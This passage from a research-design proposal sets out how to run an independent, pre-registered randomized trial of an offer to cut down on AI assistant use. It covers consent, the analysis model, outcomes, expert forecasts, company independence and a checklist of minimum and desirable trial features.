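The consent form should explain that chance decides who gets the offer, and that researchers don't know whether cutting down helps, harms or does nothing. This may reduce demand effects. Angelucci and colleagues tested for these by telling a random subset of women the study's main hypothesis, which didn't make the app's apparent effects any larger. This trial could easily include the same test. Friends and relatives should give their own consent, and participants should be able to withdraw access to their records without leaving the trial.

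### Registration and independence

Before recruiting anyone, researchers should register the main outcome, the table of events and the exact analysis:

loneliness at month 12 = *a* + *b* × offer + *c* × loneliness at the start + error

Here "offer" is 1 for people who got the offer and 0 for everyone else, so *b* is the effect of making the offer. The French and Mexican trials both planned analyses of this form, with some extra adjustments. Researchers can test the code on invented data first, which makes them less likely to need a later change of method like the one in the Stanford trial.

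Fréget and colleagues registered several main outcomes and corrected for the number of tests within each group of related outcomes. A single main outcome is simpler and gives the trial a better chance of detecting an effect on it, but it means choosing loneliness over other outcomes that readers may care about just as much. The plan should list those as secondary outcomes, with a similar correction.

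As part of the plan, researchers could also invite predictions of the trial's results, because without a record of what people expected, it is easy to claim afterwards that a result was obvious. Angelucci and colleagues asked economists and mental health experts to forecast their results. Experts expected the app to improve mental health by 0.13 SD after three weeks, but the effect after a month was about 0.30 SD.

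The company that makes the assistant shouldn't pay for the trial, choose which outcomes are measured or have any say over publication. It could help participants export their records under a published contract. Running the trial inside a company's product would make recruitment easier, but the trial would lose that independence and wouldn't record participants' use of other assistants.

### Checklist

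| Part of the trial | Minimum | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A random offer, with use left to participants | A third group with an offer to cut down only on personal conversations |
| Money | The same average payment in both groups | A pilot that compares several payment levels |
| Size | A calculation that allows for uptake and dropout | Enough people to compare lonely participants with others |
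| Exposure | Days of use across all assistants, from records where possible | Purpose of use, and a count of what agents do |
| Dose | An analysis based on assignment, with self-chosen use reported separately | Several randomly assigned levels of encouragement |
| Outcomes | Full loneliness scale at the start and at month 12 | Friends' reports, meals eaten alone and phone records |
| Follow-up | Surveys for everyone, including people who ignore the offer | A further survey three months after the offer ends |
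| Events | A written rule for each event before recruitment starts | Recruitment spread over six months |
| Missing answers | Dropout reported by group, with trimming bounds | Permission to use records after someone stops answering |
| Safety | A distress rule, a clinician and an independent committee | A test of whether the offer harms people who rely on AI for support |
| Consent | Plain information about records and monitoring | The option to withdraw records but stay in the trial |
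| Reporting | A registered analysis, published whatever the result | Open data and code, and expert predictions |
| Independence | No company control over design, analysis or publication | No company money |
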